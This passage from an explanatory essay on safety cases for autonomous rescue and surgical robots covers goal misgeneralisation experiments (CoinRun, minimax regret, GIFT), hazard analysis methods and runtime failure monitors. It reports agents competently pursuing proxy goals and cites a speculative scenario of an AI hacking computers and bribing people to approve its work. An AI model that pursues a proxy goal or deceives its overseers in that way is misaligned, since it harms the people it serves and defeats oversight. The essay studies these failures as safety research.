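The standard agent collected 59% of the coins, but a baseline program that took no account of coins collected almost as many. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a developer might conclude that the agent had half-learned the task. Any test of a robot's goal needs a similar baseline, because robots also achieve things by accident.

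The ACE agent's higher score alone doesn't prove it had a different goal, since better dodging would also raise the score. Its behaviour in one level is more convincing. Both agents jumped past the coin, but the standard agent then kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent turned back.

Aligned AI made large claims for this result. The paper concludes that it points to how people could trust autonomous agents "even in novel and critical situations". In the company's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, Gorman calls the benchmark "the linchpin" for cars that can drive on unfamiliar streets and robots that can cope with changing surroundings. Kahn (2023) was more careful in a *Fortune* article about the company, describing what the method could achieve "if it holds up in real-world testing".

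The CoinRun experiment showed that an agent in a video game could recover the intended goal with no new reward and one answer from a person, but this is weak evidence about cars and robots. CoinRun has two obvious candidate goals, and anyone can tell which picture shows the right one. A surgical robot might have dozens of candidates that differ in ways a surgeon couldn't judge from a picture. The ACE agent also had 50 harmless levels to explore and plenty of extra practice before its test, whereas a rescue robot can't practice in a building that has just collapsed. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and outsiders can't easily investigate why because the algorithm is proprietary.

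Kahn reports that Armstrong, Aligned AI's chief technology officer, saw good progress with half as many examples and hoped to eventually need none. Needing none would remove the need to rehearse, but there seem to be no published tests of ACE on a physical robot or car since then.

Armstrong now treats the wider problem as unsolved. His 2026 essay *Value generalisation 2* argues that current AI systems lack the human ability to carry concepts and values into new situations, however well they do on benchmarks. The discussion below the essay includes an overstated claim that fully autonomous cars don't exist, mainly because their software can't handle novelty consistently. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, although their failures in unusual situations give the claim some support. One commenter suggests that household robotics would test generalisation better than most benchmarks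 do, which seems right, since new, unplanned arrangements keep turning up in homes.

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) sets out a programme that would need a small research team and funding from grants or investment. The planned results include demonstrations on toy problems and benchmarks, so the programme has yet to move from games to dangerous physical work.

### Training on the worst cases

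A few well-chosen training levels may be able to fix a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a program can find those levels when people don't know what to look for.

They first define the kind of change that causes trouble. A level is one complete set-up of the environment, such as a maze with its walls, mouse and cheese. A level distinguishes the proxy goal from the true goal if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short on the true goal by more than some amount $C$. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the goals, and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets in deployment do. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. In the original CoinRun training, $\alpha$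 was exactly 0.

Ordinary training is meant to maximize the average score, but in practice it stops slightly below the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$, the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, is no larger than that gap, an agent that follows the proxy can count as fully trained. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals. An agent that is perfect at the proxy loses at most 0.001 from its average training score, too little to notice. If nine in ten of the levels it meets after training distinguish the goals, and it loses more than 0.8 on each of those, its average loss there exceeds 0.72.

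The alternative is to train against regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score in a given level. In symbols, the regret of an agent's way of acting $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected score. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary offers it mazes with the cheese somewhere else until it stops doing so. This is minimax regret training, because the agent minimises the maximum regret that the adversary can find. If the worst regret in any possible level is small, the average regret in use must be small too, however common the distinguishing levels become. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of the method.

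Real training methods only approximate the ideal. The team tested them in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on random levels learned the wrong goal unless that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese usually sat in the corner, every regret-based method avoided the proxy at 1%. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and knew the true best score for each, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

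In practice, a developer would rarely know the true best score. When the editing method relied instead on the best score seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom scored high there by luck. The adversary therefore underestimated how much better the agent could do and chose the wrong levels.

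A safety case could use this method, but the guarantee covers only situations that the developer's simulator can produce, and it requires a reliable reward in all of them. If every simulated victim wears overalls, no adversary can reveal that clothing matters. The safety case then assumes that the simulator can generate every important difference, rather than that the team has found every credible hazard. This is still some progress, because an automated search can try combinations that a human team would never think of.

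### Inferring what the person meant

Many robots learn from demonstrations and have to infer the reward, because the person demonstrating never writes one down. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant it to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage.

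GIFT (Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards) uses a language model (GPT-4o in these experiments) to close this gap. The model compares the person's demonstrations with movements the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path across the table, and writes a short statement of the purpose behind the difference. When the robot later encounters new objects, the model judges which ones matter for that purpose. The system treats each relevant object as the corresponding object from training and the rest as distractions, so the robot can use its learned reward without retraining.

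Amin and colleagues tested this with more than 50 unseen objects in four simulated tabletop tasks: moving a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a bag and putting things in a drawer. They measured how often the learned reward gave the higher score to whichever of two movements a person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in the packing and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. The rival methods matched objects by appearance or name. When the goal was to pack art supplies, they tended to confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush or a broomstick, and to miss modelling clay.

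Unlike ACE, GIFT has been tested on a physical robot, a Franka arm with seven joints. The team repeated two of the tasks with real objects, and the reward correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone. The result is modest because the researchers compared the scores of a few possible movements, each with a different object, and nobody could have been hurt. It shows that the method works with demonstrations from a real arm, but not how it would perform where a wrong inference could injure someone.

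GIFT is attractive for a safety case because it states the inferred purpose as a sentence. A surgeon could read "keep the hook away from blood vessels" and object that it should say "away from blood vessels and nerves". But the sentence may be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT can't yet indicate uncertainty about it or decline to act. In the experiments, the system also received descriptions of the objects in words, whereas a robot working in smoke or blood would first have to recognise them.

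### Objections

Sceptics can reasonably reply that most robots fail because of poor perception or skill. The spleen robot mistook hovering for contact and got stuck in a deep cut, and neither error came from pursuing the wrong goal. Kahn introduces the subject with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He says this happened because the car's training data had shown people only on crossings. He cites no investigation for that explanation, but if it is right, this was also a failure of perception, because the car did not recognise a person. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend most of it on improving perception and movement.

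This argument is a good one for setting priorities but a weaker one for ignoring goals. Nobody has a reliable count of failures caused by wrong goals, and Shah and colleagues call for research to estimate how common they are. Ordinary testing is also poor at revealing these failures, so a low count from it would not be very reassuring.

The boundary between perception and goals is also blurred. Shah and colleagues apply their term to image classifiers, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. By that standard, the spleen robot's contact classifier, which had probably learned to respond to a tool near pooled blood, also had a wrong goal. A term this broad is less useful, because it makes almost any learned shortcut a misaligned goal. It seems better to reserve "wrong goal" for a robot that perceives the scene adequately and then competently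 brings about something else. But tests fail to reveal both kinds of fault because the misleading cue and the real target always appeared together, so it is worth separating them in training and testing whichever label applies.

The objection that a narrow robot has no goals in any useful sense is right about some machines. The spleen robot follows a programmed path, and anyone can find out what it is aiming at by reading the code. Talk of goals becomes useful when a learned system chooses between outcomes, such as which room to search first or which bleed to treat. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so the robot needs no inner desire. If "it heads for overalls" predicts where the robot will go next better than any list of fixed reactions, the description is useful to a safety engineer.

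The case for studying the goals of rescue robots doesn't depend on speculation about far more powerful machines. A robot that drives past a trapped child to reach some clothing does enough harm to justify the work, even if it deceives no one. Shah and colleagues do speculate about a future programming system that hacks computers and bribes people to approve its work. They call the details of this story "quite implausible" but say they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

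The most practical objection is that limits and supervision take less work. A cap on a surgical tool's force, or a boundary the tool can't cross, protects the patient whatever goal the robot is pursuing. Where a simple limit prevents the harm, a team should use it first. Shah and colleagues themselves recommend monitoring systems while they are in use. They also suggest training several models that all fit the data and deferring to a person when the models disagree, though they warn that this may be too cautious. Excess caution matters wherever stopping also does harm, as the comparison of $pH$ with $S$ showed.

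Limits are less effective at preventing harm from inaction. The robot that drives past the child breaks no rule about speed, force or distance. It looks competent, so a supervisor watching for stalls and collisions may see nothing wrong. The radio link to the supervisor may also have failed.

It may also be too late to correct the robot after its first failure. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that earned reward by chopping trees and kept learning as it worked. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly all the trees, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent could not recover. Learning from mistakes is likewise not enough for a surgical or rescue robot if its first mistake could kill the person it is meant to help.

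The amount of work needed on a robot's goals therefore depends on how much the robot decides for itself and whether simple limits would catch its worst choices. A robot that sutures along an approved line needs little of this work, while a rescue robot that chooses whom to look for when out of radio contact needs a great deal. For a robot in between, varying some of the training examples may take no more effort than building another layer of supervision, since varying 2% of the levels made a large difference in CoinRun.

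### Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

When a robot fails a trial, its team has to determine whether it lacked the ability or pursued the wrong goal, because the remedies differ. More practice in the same yard may help a robot that can't climb over rubble, but if a robot has wrongly learned to follow overalls, that practice would only make it better at reaching them.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell whether an agent has a wrong goal or has lost a skill. They calculate how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, $p_{\text{agt}}$, and how probable it would be if the agent were only reacting to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule, $p_{\text{dev}}$. If the agent scores badly and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$, it has a wrong goal. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of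 0.9999 that the paths designed to show a wrong goal were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for those designed to show a lost skill. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so a robotics team needs experiments instead.

Suppose the rescue robot drives past a dummy in pyjamas. Its team could take these steps, in a test yard or a simulator:

1. Check what the robot detected. If its logs show that it never registered a person, start with perception. Some learned controllers have no separate detector to check, and for those the team has to rely on the remaining steps.
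2. Check whether the intended task is within reach. Following Shah and colleagues, give the robot a small amount of extra training, or a clearer instruction if it accepts them, and repeat the trial. If it soon succeeds, it probably had the skill already. If it needs nearly as much training as a new robot, the skill was missing.
3. Write down the suspected proxy goal, then separate it from the real one. Hang empty overalls on a chair in one room and put a dummy in pyjamas in another. Predict where the robot will go before starting it.
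4. Remove the real target altogether, as Shah and colleagues did with the invisible coin. If the robot behaves just as before, the target was not guiding it.
5. Compare the results with a baseline. Work out how often a robot that ignored people would come across them by accident, and don't count those finds as successes.

| What the robot does | Likely fault | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls, wanders or hits things, and improves only slowly with extra training | Missing skill | Give it more practice and better hardware, or restrict where it may work |
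| Crosses the rubble well but never registers the dummy in pyjamas | Perception | Train and test the detector on people in varied clothing |
| Registers the dummy, passes it and goes straight to the empty overalls, but improves quickly with extra training | Wrong goal | Train it where people and overalls appear separately, then repeat the test with other cues |

The results won't always be this clear. Extra training can teach a missing skill as well as reveal an existing one, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. The team should therefore try several amounts of training and see how quickly the robot improves. A robot can also have more than one fault, such as poor vision and a preference for overalls.

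A surgical team could run the same test on artificial tissue. If a robot has learned to cut along a line that always had a dye mark beside it, the team can move the mark, remove it, or put it beside a vessel that the robot must not cut. If the robot still cuts along the correct line each time, it is not relying on the dye. It might still be relying on the angle of the lamp or the position of the clamps, which the team would need to test separately.

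## Setting the operating limits and finding the hazards

A team can move the lamp or the clamps in a test only if it has thought of them as possible cues. The first three stages of SACE, the York method for building safety cases, make this kind of thinking systematic. They amount to six steps:

1. State what the robot may do alone.
2. Define its operating domain.
3. Write operating scenarios, the sequences of events that the robot may go through in that domain.
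4. Analyse each decision the robot takes in those scenarios.
5. List the hazardous scenarios.
6. Write a safe operating concept, the rules that keep those hazards in check.

The team returns to an earlier step whenever a later one exposes a mistake in it. As an example, suppose a team is developing a 40 kg four-legged robot to search partly collapsed blocks of flats for survivors. The robot and all the figures about it are invented.

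### What the robot may do and where

The search robot may walk, choose its route, decide where to look and report what it finds. It may not move rubble, force doors or touch anyone. A human coordinator outside the building decides where to send the rescue crews. Many robots act alone for only part of a job, so the safety case must state which part. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load its packages.

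The team then defines the operating domain:

| Condition | Limits of the search robot's domain |
|---|---|
| Structure | Concrete-framed blocks of up to four storeys |
| Ground | Steps of up to 30 cm, slopes of up to 30 degrees, floors that can carry the robot |
| Air | At least 3 m of visibility, no flammable gas |
| Water | Up to 10 cm deep |
| People | Adults and children, awake or unconscious, in the open or partly buried |
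| Radio | Gaps of up to ten minutes |

Choosing the level of detail is the hard part. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a domain listing only "walls" and "doors" omits the fact that some sensors can't detect translucent ones. For the search robot, listing only "people" would omit the difference between someone waving and someone covered in dust the same colour as the rubble. But too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. Splitting each of the six conditions into five levels would give 15,625 combinations.

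The domain should also include things unrelated to the task. A frightened dog might run at the search robot, or a neighbour might climb in to look for a relative.

In one possible operating scenario, the robot reaches a bedroom doorway half blocked by a fallen slab. It crosses the slab, scans the room, reports to the coordinator and moves on to the next flat, where the radio link drops. The team breaks this scenario into steps and marks the points where the robot needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone is in the room, and the points where it has to choose what to do. Here it has to choose whether to cross the slab, how to report the room, and what to do without a radio link.

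Experienced reviewers can check whether the scenarios are realistic, and the team can compare them with records from robots already in use. For rescue robots, those records will build up slowly.

### From decisions to hazards

For each decision, the team lists what might be true, what the robot might believe, and what it could do, then works out the outcome of each combination. This is useful because the worst outcome can be one without a collision, as in the decision about how to report the bedroom.

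| The room is really | The robot believes it is | The robot reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Occupied | "Person found" | A crew comes |
| Occupied | Occupied | "No one found" | The crew passes by and the person may die |
| Occupied | Empty | "No one found" | The crew passes by and the person may die |
| Occupied | Empty | "Not fully searched" | Help comes later, after a second look |
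| Empty | Occupied | "Person found" | A crew enters a dangerous room for nothing |
| Empty | Empty | "No one found" | Safe |
| Empty | Empty | "Not fully searched" | Someone wastes time on a second look |

Two rows have the same fatal outcome for different reasons. In one, the robot fails to perceive the person. In the other, it detects the person but reports that no one is there, which could happen if it had learned to look for orange overalls.

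Hawkins and colleagues describe the final hazardous scenario by what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings, and its decision. They leave out the robot's belief because it is only a possible cause. Here, the robot is searching a flat, a room is occupied, and the robot reports that it found no one. The rules then have to prevent that report whether the cause is a dirty lens or a proxy goal.

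### The rules

The safe operating concept combines the definition of "sufficiently safe" with rules for the behaviour of the whole robot. "The camera shall have a wide view" would be premature, since the team can work out what each part must do once it has a design. For the three decisions, the hazards and rules might be:

| Decision | Hazardous scenarios | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the slab? | Someone is under the slab and the robot steps on it. The slab is loose and the robot brings it down across the only exit. The slab is sound, but the robot turns back and never finds the person beyond it. | The robot shall look and listen for a person under the slab, then press on it with one foot. If it detects a person or the slab moves, it shall find another route. If there is none, it shall report the room as not searched. |
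| How to report the room? | The room is occupied and the robot reports no one. The room is empty and the robot reports a person. | The robot shall report "no one found" only if it has seen 95% of the floor and stood still to listen for 60 seconds. Otherwise it shall report "not fully searched" and mark what it missed. |
| What to do without radio? | The robot has found someone and keeps searching, so nobody hears of it. The robot waits in a doorway that people need to escape through. | The robot shall search for up to five more minutes, then return to where it last had a signal. If it has found someone, it shall return at once. It shall not wait in doorways or on stairs. |

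Rules like these can make the robot's reports less useful. In a cluttered bedroom the robot might never see 95% of the floor, and if it reported nearly every room as "not fully searched", the coordinator would learn very little. Comparing $pH$ with $S$ helps to set the threshold. If missing a survivor is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, the robot should report "no one found" only when the chance that someone is there is below 1%.

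The safe operating concept can also include a reduced operating domain, a smaller set of conditions that applies after a fault. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place. If the search robot's heat camera failed, the team could restrict the robot to well-lit rooms, or let it keep searching everywhere but stop it from reporting "no one found". The second option seems better here, because any person the robot finds is still worth reporting.

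### Looking for unsafe commands

Analysing the robot's decisions one at a time can miss problems that arise between the robot and the people around it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method designed to find these problems. STPA starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the engines on landing. The sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for the sensors, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

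An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, the team looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. In the collapsed building, one command is the coordinator's order for silence on the site, which lets the robot listen for survivors:

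| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | A generator drowns out faint tapping |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | A crew member keeps quiet instead of shouting a warning |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot has already listened and reported no one |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The generator restarts after 20 of the robot's 60 seconds |

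The team turns each entry into a constraint. For instance, the coordinator must keep the site quiet until the robot has finished listening. This constraint exposes a gap in the design, because the robot cannot signal to the coordinator that it has finished. Finally, the team works out why each unsafe command might occur. Even if the robot follows its rules, the coordinator might misread "no one found" on a screen as "empty" and send a crew away from an occupied room, and someone could die.

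STPA can also reveal hazards missing from the list. Suppose the team notices that the robot might call out to survivors while a crew next door is listening for tapping. If this matches none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise considering a new one, in this case interfering with another search.

Leveson and Thomas say that an STPA control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close components are or how fire spreads. The search robot's diagram, for example, would not show that a wall the robot brushes past is holding up a slab two floors above. To find that out, the team would need drawings of the building and someone who understands structures. STPA also considers the worst case and ignores existing safeguards and how likely an event is, so it produces a long list that is not ranked by importance.

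Leveson and Thomas claim that in many comparisons STPA found everything the older methods found and more, with less effort. They are describing their own method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. They also say that the list of four ways a command can be unsafe is provably complete. Even if it is, it covers only the kinds of unsafe command, and nobody has a complete list of the circumstances in which a command could be unsafe.

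### Known and unknown scenarios

The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), starts from scenarios. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, because the specification left something out or the technology wasn't good enough. A triggering condition is whatever in the scenario sets off the problem. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway.

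The standard sorts scenarios into a grid, shown here for the search robot:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The robot walks along a clear corridor | A person lies under a slab on the robot's route |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered a certain kind of curtain, and it turns out to cause no trouble | Any example written here would move up a row |

The aim is to make the group of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. The team tests the known hazardous scenarios directly. For unknown ones, the standard's recommended methods include exploring real-world scenarios and long-term fleet testing, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reviews ways to reduce road testing for vehicles and finds that all have serious gaps and none can fully replace it.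 This is discouraging for rescue, where a team can't rely on a year of city driving to encounter unusual wreckage.

The grid is a useful reminder that unknown scenarios exist, but it does not help anyone find them. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, note that the standard provides no way to measure how large the hazardous set is. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. The standard also excludes cyberattacks, ordinary hardware and software faults, and most hazards from fire, smoke and toxic substances. A rescue team would have to cover these in some other way.

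STPA and the grid work well together, since a team can use STPA to find hazards and the grid to consider what it may still have missed. ISO's (2021) draft for comment already included an annex on using STPA. The approach is also spreading beyond roads, as ISO is drafting a similar standard for earth-moving machinery.

### Why the list is never complete

Nobody can list everything that could happen, so a team can't confirm that its hazard list is complete. Reviews help, but reviewers with similar experience tend to overlook the same things. In search and rescue, the building can also change after the team finishes its list.

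A team can still estimate how fast new hazards are turning up. Suppose it runs 200 trial searches in varied wreckage and meets 15 kinds of hazard, 6 of which appear in only one search each. Imagine shuffling the 200 searches into a random order. A kind that appears in only one search would be new in the last search if that search happened to come last, which has a chance of 1 in 200. With six such kinds, the last search would bring 6/200 = 0.03 new kinds on average. In general, if $k$ kinds have each appeared in exactly one of $n$ searches, then

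$$\text{expected new kinds in the next search} \approx \frac{k}{n}.$$

This is a version of what statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. Here it means about one new kind of hazard every 33 searches.

The rate at which new hazards are found matters, and so does whether that rate falls as they are fixed. Suppose one unknown hazard arises in 1 search in 100. Two hundred searches would have an 87% chance of revealing it, and a single fix would remove the risk. Now suppose 1,000 hazards each arise in 1 search in 100,000. Together they also cause trouble about once in 100 searches, but 200 searches would reveal only about two of them. Fixing those two would leave 998, so the risk would barely fall. A discovery rate that stays level despite repeated fixes suggests that many rare hazards remain. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a long tail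 of rare events, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any developer can afford.

The estimate applies only to searches like those in the trials, so two hundred runs in a dry training yard give no information about flooded basements. It also counts only the hazards that someone notices. The team can spot a false "no one found" in the yard because it knows where it put the dummies, but in a real building nobody may ever learn that the room was occupied. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the harm from one new kind of hazard every 33 searches could be anything from scratched paint to a death.

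### Recording doubt about the list

The safety case for the spleen robot assumed, without supporting argument, that the team had found every credible hazard. SACE replaces this assumption with an assurance claim point, a mark on the diagram where the case needs a separate argument about how much confidence is justified. For the hazard list, that argument covers how the team looked for hazards and checked the results.

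The claim in the SACE template is still that the team has identified all hazardous scenarios, which nobody could establish. Hawkins and colleagues explain it more modestly as identifying them sufficiently, and a team would do better to write that in the claim itself. For the search robot, the record might read:

- Claim: the list is good enough for searches in the stated domain under a coordinator. It is not complete.
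- Methods: decision analysis, STPA, 200 trial searches, and a review by two rescue crews who had no part in the design.
- Known gaps: no trial included fire or an aftershock, and nobody has analysed which walls support which slabs.
- Discovery rate: about three new kinds per 100 searches, and not yet falling.
- Consequences: the coordinator does not rule out a room on the robot's report alone, and the team reviews the list after every mission.

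The last entry is the most important, because admitting doubt protects nobody unless it changes how people use the robot.

### Narrow and wide domains

A narrow domain makes all of this easier. If the search robot worked only on solid ground floors, in daylight and with constant radio contact, the team could test most of the conditions it would meet. But a crew could usually walk into those rooms without a robot. A domain that covered every collapsed building would make the robot far more useful, but the team would have little evidence that it was safe in most of them.

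A narrow operating domain also reduces risk only if people keep to it. If someone is calling for help from a smoke-filled stairwell and only the robot can reach them, a coordinator might well send it in even if the safety case excludes those conditions. The team should therefore expect the most pressure to exceed the limits where its evidence is weakest. It could start with the domain its evidence supports and widen one condition at a time, for instance by running trials in 1 m of visibility before lowering the minimum from 3 m to 1 m.

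A limit that the robot cannot sense is more dangerous than one that is too wide. The search robot's domain includes only floors that can carry it, but the robot can't sense how strong a floor is, so it could walk onto a weak one without detecting that it had left its domain. If the floor gave way and the robot fell on someone below, the safety case would still be technically correct, because it covers only floors that can carry the robot.

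One remedy is to replace the limit with something the robot can measure, leaving a margin for error. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose operating domain has a maximum rain intensity. The car instead treats its wipers switching to rapid as the limit, which is safe because they switch before the rain reaches the maximum. The search robot could test a floor by pressing on it with one foot, but this leaves no safety margin. The robot can't apply its full weight without already standing there, so a floor might pass the test and then give way.

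Instead, a structural engineer could confirm that the floors are safe, but that assessment would hold only until the next aftershock. The team could also include weak floors in the operating domain and make a fall less harmful. For example, the robot could search each building from the bottom up, so that it checks the space below each floor before stepping onto it and can avoid floors with someone underneath.

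## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and choosing what to do

A robot may leave its operating domain even if it can measure all of the domain's limits, so it needs a way to notice and a plan for what to do next. Stage 7 of SACE requires the team to show that the robot recognises when it is leaving its domain, stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction, and keeps the risk acceptable while it is outside.

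Hawkins and colleagues describe several ways a robot can end up acting alone outside its domain. Conditions may change suddenly, or the robot may recognise the boundary late or not at all. It may recognise the boundary in time but find nobody to take over, so carrying on alone is the safest option. The boundary can also be vague. For example, a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow has no clear instruction for sleet.

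### Recognising the edge of the domain

No robot will recognise the boundary of its domain perfectly, so the team has to decide how the robot will approximate it. The robot may use a proxy measurement, such as wiper setting in place of rainfall. It may also leave a margin by operating within a smaller domain than the real one. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses a single wind limit of 12 km/h. This limit is simpler to check, but it protects the drone from gusts only if strong gusts are rare in light winds.

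The right margin depends on how inaccurate the robot's readings can be and how slowly it can respond. The search robot for collapsed flats may enter water up to 10 cm deep. Suppose its depth reading can be 2 cm too low, the water can rise by 1 cm a minute, and the robot needs three minutes to climb out. It should then turn back when the reading reaches 5 cm. This means it will turn back from some puddles it could have crossed.

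Near a limit, a noisy sensor can make a robot switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The search robot might turn back at 5 cm of water and resume only below 3 cm. Hawkins and colleagues suggest biasing the thresholds towards early recognition, and perhaps counting the robot as outside for some minimum time.

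Some domains also have gaps in the middle, so a single upper or lower limit would not describe them. For example, a system that looks for tumours in scans might be valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its training data covered only those ages.

Under SACE, the team checks four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each case, the robot might recognise the boundary at the wrong time, identify it incorrectly, or keep an old reading for too long or not long enough. That makes 12 checks for a simple boundary. For a complicated boundary, tests can cover only a sample of the possible situations, so the team may also need simulation and analysis.

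### Four states and a minimum risk strategy

The team then draws a transition model, which shows how the robot can move between four states:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | Normal operation | Higher risk, and should be brief |
| **Not acting alone** | Safe if someone has taken control in time | Safe if someone has taken control in time |

The model is useful because it separates changes in the surroundings from changes in who is in control. A robot that is already outside its domain should never start acting alone, for example, and if it does, its detection or processing has failed. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. Its software might keep control for too long as the channel narrows, or give up control in a wide stretch when the crew isn't ready.

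For some robots, the bottom row of the table needs to be split. If a search robot stops operating autonomously while out of radio contact, nobody is in control, and a motionless robot in a stairwell poses different hazards from one that a person is driving.

The minimum risk strategy sets out what the robot does once it is outside its operating domain. Often the best plan is to get back inside, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises again. A car in extreme weather can't do this, because it can't change the weather. A strategy can also combine several behaviours. For example, a satellite that loses contact with the ground may turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and listen for commands. Teams have to choose the strategy by imagining conditions outside the domain, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis can't cover conditions the teams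 fail to imagine.

### How robots detect unfamiliar input

Unfamiliar situations can also arise well inside the domain, as happened when the spleen robot was above pooled blood. To catch them, a team can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the robot during operation and can trigger a fallback. The monitor looks for input or behaviour unlike what the robot encountered in training, rather than checking a list of named conditions.

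One way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to measure how far the robot's camera images are from its training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. A monitor compares each new list with those from training and raises an alarm if it is too far from all of them. This method needs no examples of failure, but it can raise an alarm over an unusual image that is harmless. It can also miss a failure in which each image looks normal, as may happen when a needle slips slowly out of a gripper.

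Another method is to train several controllers on the same examples, each from a different random starting point, and compare their commands. The commands tend to agree in situations with many training examples and differ in those with few, so disagreement suggests the situation is unfamiliar. However, because the controllers share the same gaps in their training, they may all make the same mistake.

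Both methods produce a score for how unusual something is, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to set that threshold with a guaranteed error rate, under stated assumptions. In its simplest form for a robot, it works as follows:

1. Run the robot in its intended conditions and keep $n$ successful runs.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
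3. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$, and use the peak at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

With 19 successful runs and a rate of 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If the robot makes another successful run in the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run's peak has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds whatever the score measures and however its values are spread.

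The guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability of any set of results. New lighting, different tissue or a worn instrument can break this assumption. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. Stricter limits on the false alarm rate require more data, and guaranteeing a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 successful runs.

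In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on four surgery-related tasks. In simulation, a robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. A physical da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot, pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt (a small tube). Their monitor learned from successful demonstrations what the camera normally shows after a given sequence of images and commands. It raised an alarm when the actual image fitted that pattern too poorly. They set the alarm threshold for each task from 19 successful runs, then tested the monitor on 320 failed and 80 successful runs.

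| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of images and commands | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Unusual single images, better of two methods | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three controllers | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |

These results come from a camera on the robot's wrist, except those for the disagreement method, which also used a fixed camera looking at the whole workspace. With the fixed camera alone, the best monitor detected only 46.2% of failures, and calibration could not make up for the poor view. The disagreement method detected 19 of 20 dropped needles but none of the 20 that slipped, as one might expect if all three controllers were following the same plan.

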